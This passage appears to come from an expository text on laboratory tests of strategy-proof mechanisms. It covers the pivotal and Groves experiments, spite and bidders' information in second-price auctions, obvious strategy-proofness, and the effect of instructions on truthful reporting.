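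In the pivotal treatment, two people decide whether to carry out a project that is worth −6 to one of them, the opponent, and 8 to the other, the supporter. Each reports a whole number, and the project goes ahead if the two numbers add up to zero or more. Since the true values add up to 2, it should go ahead.

The Groves treatment resembles the earlier example of choosing the size of a park. One person's ideal size is 12 and the other's is 17, each reports an ideal between 0 and 24, and the rule chooses the average. Someone with ideal p who reports r, while the other person reports s, earns

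218.5 − (5/14)[(r − p)² + (s − p)²]

points, rounded to a whole number. A subject's own report affects only the first square, so the truth is best whatever the other person does.

The experimenters never explained either rule. They gave each subject a table of the subject's own payoffs for all 625 combinations of choices, with the options numbered from 1 to 25. Subjects did not see their partner's payoffs or know that there were two types of player, so they had no basis for a common prior.

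| | Pivotal treatment | Groves treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant choices for each subject | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Nash equilibria among the 625 pairs of choices | 327 | 1 |
| Points for each person if both are truthful | 210 | 210 |
| Cost of choosing option 25 against a truthful partner, for the opponent or the person with ideal 12 | 0 | 52 |
| Pairs in which both made a dominant choice | 90 of 180 | 146 of 180 |

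In the pivotal treatment, reporting one less than the true value is as good as reporting the truth, so each person has two dominant choices rather than one. Even so, both people made a dominant choice in only half of the pairs, compared with 81% in the Groves treatment. If partners chose independently, about 71% of individual choices were dominant in the pivotal treatment and 90% in the Groves treatment. The difference between the treatments was statistically significant in eight of the ten rounds, though in two of those eight only at the 10% level.

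Saijo and Yamato conclude that the designer of a new strategy-proof rule should check whether it has the rectangular property, the condition that makes such a rule secure. If it doesn't, the designer should test it in the laboratory before relying on it.

### The bad equilibria hardly appeared

The pivotal treatment had 165 equilibria in which the project did not go ahead, but only one of the 180 pairs ended up in one. Of the other pairs that did not make the dominant choices, 60 were in equilibria in which the project went ahead. The remaining 29 were not in equilibrium, so at least one player in each could have gained by choosing differently, and in all 29 the project did not go ahead. The wrong decision therefore came up in 30 of the 180 cases.

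The next table shows four combinations of reports, with the opponent's points first.

| | Supporter reports 0 | Supporter reports 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent reports −15 | 294, 182 | 196, 182 |
| Opponent reports −6 | 294, 182 | 210, 210 |

The top left cell is a bad equilibrium. The supporter could get the project only by reporting at least 15, and would then pay for the opponent's exaggerated loss. In the top right cell, the opponent pays 7 to block the project, which leaves him 14 points worse off than if he had told the truth.

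The pair together earn 476 points in the bad equilibrium, compared with 420 when both make a dominant choice, because nobody has to make a payment. Saijo and Yamato suggest that this pressures people to abandon their dominant choices. But subjects who changed partners every round and couldn't see each other's payoffs had no easy way to coordinate on such an outcome.

The 60 harmless equilibria led to the right decision, but generally not to the right payments. If the project goes ahead, the supporter pays the loss that the opponent reports. An opponent who reports −1 instead of −6 loses nothing, but he reduces the supporter's payment from 6 to 1.

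By the later rounds, about nine pairs in ten in the pivotal treatment were in some Nash equilibrium. *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria* (Hagiwara, 2019) explains how pairs can get there without both subjects recognising a dominant choice. If one subject finds it, the other needs only a best reply to it, which should be easier to find. It was very easy in this experiment, because the opponent has 11 best replies among his 25 options if the supporter reports 8, and the supporter has 15 if the opponent reports −6.

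The experiment gives good evidence that people misreport when doing so doesn't lower their payoff, but much weaker evidence that they will settle into an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

It also can't isolate the effect of making truth-telling strictly best. Rounding in the Groves treatment creates a few ties between the truth and the numbers next to it, so truth-telling is only weakly dominant in both treatments. The two payoff tables also look very different. In the pivotal table, a subject's payoff takes at most two values for any given choice by the partner, and the subject has to compare many long blocks of these values to find the dominant choices. In the Groves table, the payoff peaks in the same place whatever the partner chooses, so a subject who looks at one or two cases has probably found the peak.

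### What bidders know about their rivals

In theory, information about rivals changes bids in a first-price auction but not in a second-price auction. Kim and Che's *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions* shows that this also holds when bidders know the values of some rivals but not others.

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007) tested these predictions in an experiment that varied what bidders knew about their rivals, and they report strong support for the theory. Observing how bids changed with this information also helped them separate beliefs from other motives. They found a role for risk aversion in first-price auctions and for spite, the wish to reduce a rival's gain, in second-price auctions.

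Spite matters because strategy-proofness assumes that people care only about their own payoffs. Suppose Ann bids against Bob in a second-price auction. Her value is 0.6, and she dislikes Bob gaining ten units as much as losing one herself. If she believes that Bob bids his value and that it is uniform on [0, 1], her best bid is (0.6 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.64. If she thinks his value is uniform on [0, 0.8], her best bid is about 0.62. So she overbids, as people do in the laboratory, and her bid depends on her beliefs about Bob.

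Knowing other bidders' values also makes spite less risky. If Ann's value is 60 and she knows that Bob's is 90 and that he will bid it, she can bid 85 and reduce his profit by 25 points without losing anything herself. If she doesn't know Bob's value, a bid of 85 might win at a loss.

Rodrigo Velez and Alexander Brown, in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, show that information can matter even without spite. They start from the laboratory finding that people choose options that pay more at least as often as options that pay less. They count an equilibrium as plausible if such behaviour can come arbitrarily close to it. Under a strategy-proof rule, no report pays more than the truth, so in a plausible equilibrium people tell the truth at least as often as any particular lie.

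This removes the worst equilibria of the second-price auction, in which Ann always bids 1 and Bob bids 0. In a plausible equilibrium Bob would sometimes bid his value, and Ann would then lose money whenever his value was higher than hers, so bidding 1 could not be her best choice. No plausible equilibrium of the auction gives the good to the bidder with the lower value.

The price can still differ from the one truthful bids would give. Suppose bids are whole numbers from 1 to 3, Ann's value is 3, Bob's is 2, and both know this. Ann bids 3. Bob knows he will lose, so he gains nothing from bidding 2 instead of 1. If he bids each half the time, the seller gets 1.5 on average instead of 2.

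Bob can shade his bid only because he is certain about Ann. If he thought the highest rival value might be 1, bidding 1 could lose him a good he would otherwise have won at a profit. Velez and Brown show that every plausible equilibrium has the right winner and the right price if each bidder thinks the highest rival value could be one step above their own or one step below it. Bidders have to consider both cases possible, but they don't have to think either is likely.

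They connect this with the folk wisdom among experimenters that dominant-strategy rules work better when people know less about one another, citing the second-price auctions of Andreoni and colleagues as an example. A bidder's beliefs don't change her best bid, but they do change how much she expects to lose by bidding something else. If she thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that a wrong bid would hurt her, her expected loss is tiny, and the result may then hold only for people who play almost exactly their best replies.

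### Whether the penalties are too small to notice

Some experimenters would say that people bid carelessly because they lose little by it. Suppose Ann's value is 60 and she faces one truthful rival whose value is uniform between 0 and 100. She expects to gain 18 points by bidding 60. If she bids 66, she loses money only when the rival's bid is between 60 and 66, which lowers her expected gain by 0.18 points, or 1%.

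The small cost can explain why bids are scattered, but not why most of them are too high. Bidding 54 also costs Ann 0.18 on average, so careless bidders should err in both directions. Spite would explain the high bids, as would a mistaken belief that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little cost because the winner doesn't pay her own bid.

The Groves treatment also fits this explanation poorly, because its penalties for small lies were tiny too. Against a truthful partner, subjects earned 210 points for reporting the truth, 209 for a report one step away, 208 for two steps and 201 for five. Most subjects chose the exact truth anyway. In the pivotal treatment, some lies lost subjects 14 or 28 points, yet far more people failed to make a dominant choice. The size of the penalty therefore seems to matter less than whether lies in every direction are penalized and whether people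 can see the penalty.

Another finding suggests that careless errors don't fully explain behavior in these tests. If errors depended only on their cost, people would make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions*, a theoretical paper from 2019, reports that Velez and Brown found violations of this pattern in the second-price auction data of Andreoni and colleagues and in the pivotal mechanism data of Cason and colleagues.

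In the extreme case, a lie never reduces the liar's payoff but still changes the outcome. Velez and Brown show that no plausible equilibrium gives the right outcome every time in this case, because people have no monetary reason to prefer the truth to the lie. They mention a 2026 experiment by Brown and colleagues that uses such a rule to study whether people tell the truth because they dislike lying.

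### Seeing that the truth is best

People may not recognize that a rule is strategy-proof. Hagiwara notes that in the experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, people were substantially more likely to be truthful in an ascending auction than in a sealed second-price auction, even though the incentives are nearly the same with private values. A bidder in the ascending auction does best to stay in until the price reaches her value.

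In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed an explanation called obvious strategy-proofness. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the point where it first differs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best.

Suppose Ann's value is 100.

- In an ascending auction, the price reaches 60 and Ann considers leaving. If she leaves, she gets zero for certain. If she stays and plans to leave at 100, the worst she can get is also zero. Once the price is above 100, staying can only lose her money. She can see what to do without thinking about anyone else.
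- In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding 100 is zero, because a rival may bid more. The best result of bidding 120 is 100, because the rival may bid nothing. To see that 100 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

Li's condition identifies the rules under which even the bidders described earlier, who compare the worst result of one bid with the best result of another, can see that bidding truthfully is best.

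Experiments on assigning objects without money give similar results. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) studies top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which each person points to their favourite object and each object points to the person with the highest priority for it. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the people in it receive the objects they point to, and the process continues with everyone else. People submit a complete ranking in one version and pick one object at a time from a menu in another. If the priorities satisfy a condition called acyclicity, there is also an obviously strategy-proof version.

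| Share of subjects who behaved truthfully | Complete ranking | Picking one object at a time | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Other priorities | 35% | 55% | Not available |

All of these differences are statistically significant. With another rule, serial dictatorship, in which people choose one after another in a fixed order, the obviously strategy-proof version again did best, but picking from menus was no better than submitting a ranking. Even in the best result in the table, nearly a quarter of the subjects departed from the truthful strategy. As the missing entry illustrates, a designer also can't always make a rule obviously strategy-proof.

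Making it obvious that truth-telling is best does not remove untruthful equilibria. In an ascending auction without a reserve, it is still an equilibrium for Ann to stay in at every price and for Bob to leave at once. The lottery of Bergemann and Morris removes this equilibrium by making truth-telling strictly best, but it doesn't make this obvious, because a bidder who submits a sealed report still has to compare her options case by case.

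### How experimenters describe the rules

People may also fail to tell the truth because they have not understood the instructions. The clearest sign of this comes from Kawagoe and Mori's experiment with the pivotal mechanism. Saijo and Yamato report that fewer than 20% of its subjects were truthful when they knew only the rules, while nearly half were truthful when they also had a payoff table. The mechanism and its equilibria were the same in both cases.

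Advice can have a similar effect. Takehito Masuda and colleagues found in 2022 that advising bidders in a multi-unit Vickrey auction to bid their true values raised the share who did so from 20% to 47%. Some of these bidders may have done what the experimenter seemed to want, so the increase doesn't establish that they understood why the advice was good. A public authority might not mind, since it can publish the same advice.

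Subjects often misunderstand even tasks with no other players. One chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), written with David Freeman, Erik Kimbrough and Garrett Petersen, studies a task in which failing to maximise earnings is clearly a mistake. Such mistakes were common with plain but fairly standard instructions. Better ways of delivering and reinforcing the instructions eliminated up to half of them.

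A strategy-proof rule can therefore fail in the laboratory partly because of its instructions, so Cason and colleagues used payoff tables to give the pivotal mechanism its best chance. Saijo and Yamato infer that a rule that fails under these conditions will probably fail elsewhere too. They do not claim that the Groves rule's success in the laboratory predicts success elsewhere, because people outside the laboratory almost never make decisions from a table of 625 payoffs.

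### The untested lottery

Nobody appears to have run a laboratory test of a second-price auction with a small added lottery. The most similar procedure in common use is one that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964 for measuring how much people value things. It amounts to the lottery with a single bidder and no auction.

The Groves treatment gives some reason to think that the lottery's penalties may be large enough to discourage big lies. Most subjects in that treatment avoided small lies that would have lost them only 1 or 2 points. Suppose a painting is worth at most 1,000 points, and Ann values it at 600. With two bidders and a 5% chance of the lottery, she loses at least 2 points on average by bidding 1,000 and at least 4.5 by bidding nothing.

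But those subjects saw their penalties in a table, as certain losses for each choice their partner might make. Ann would face a 1-in-20 chance of a lottery in which she loses 90 points on average if she bids nothing. She is unlikely to learn this from experience in a short experiment, because there is a 60% chance of no lottery in ten rounds. An experimenter could show her a table of average payoffs, but would then have to give bidders in the ordinary second-price auction a similar table, to tell whether the lottery or the table had made the difference.

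An ascending auction could help separate strictness from obviousness. Each bidder would watch a rising price without seeing who else was still in. Usually, the last bidder to stay in would win at the price where the second-to-last one left. Occasionally, the experimenter would instead pick one bidder at random, draw a secret price, and sell to that bidder if they were still in when the price reached it. Staying in until the price reaches one's value would then be both obviously dominant and strictly best. An experimenter could run this auction and the sealed-bid auction, each with and without the random sale, to measure how much strictness adds when it is easy to see that truthful bidding is best and when it isn't.
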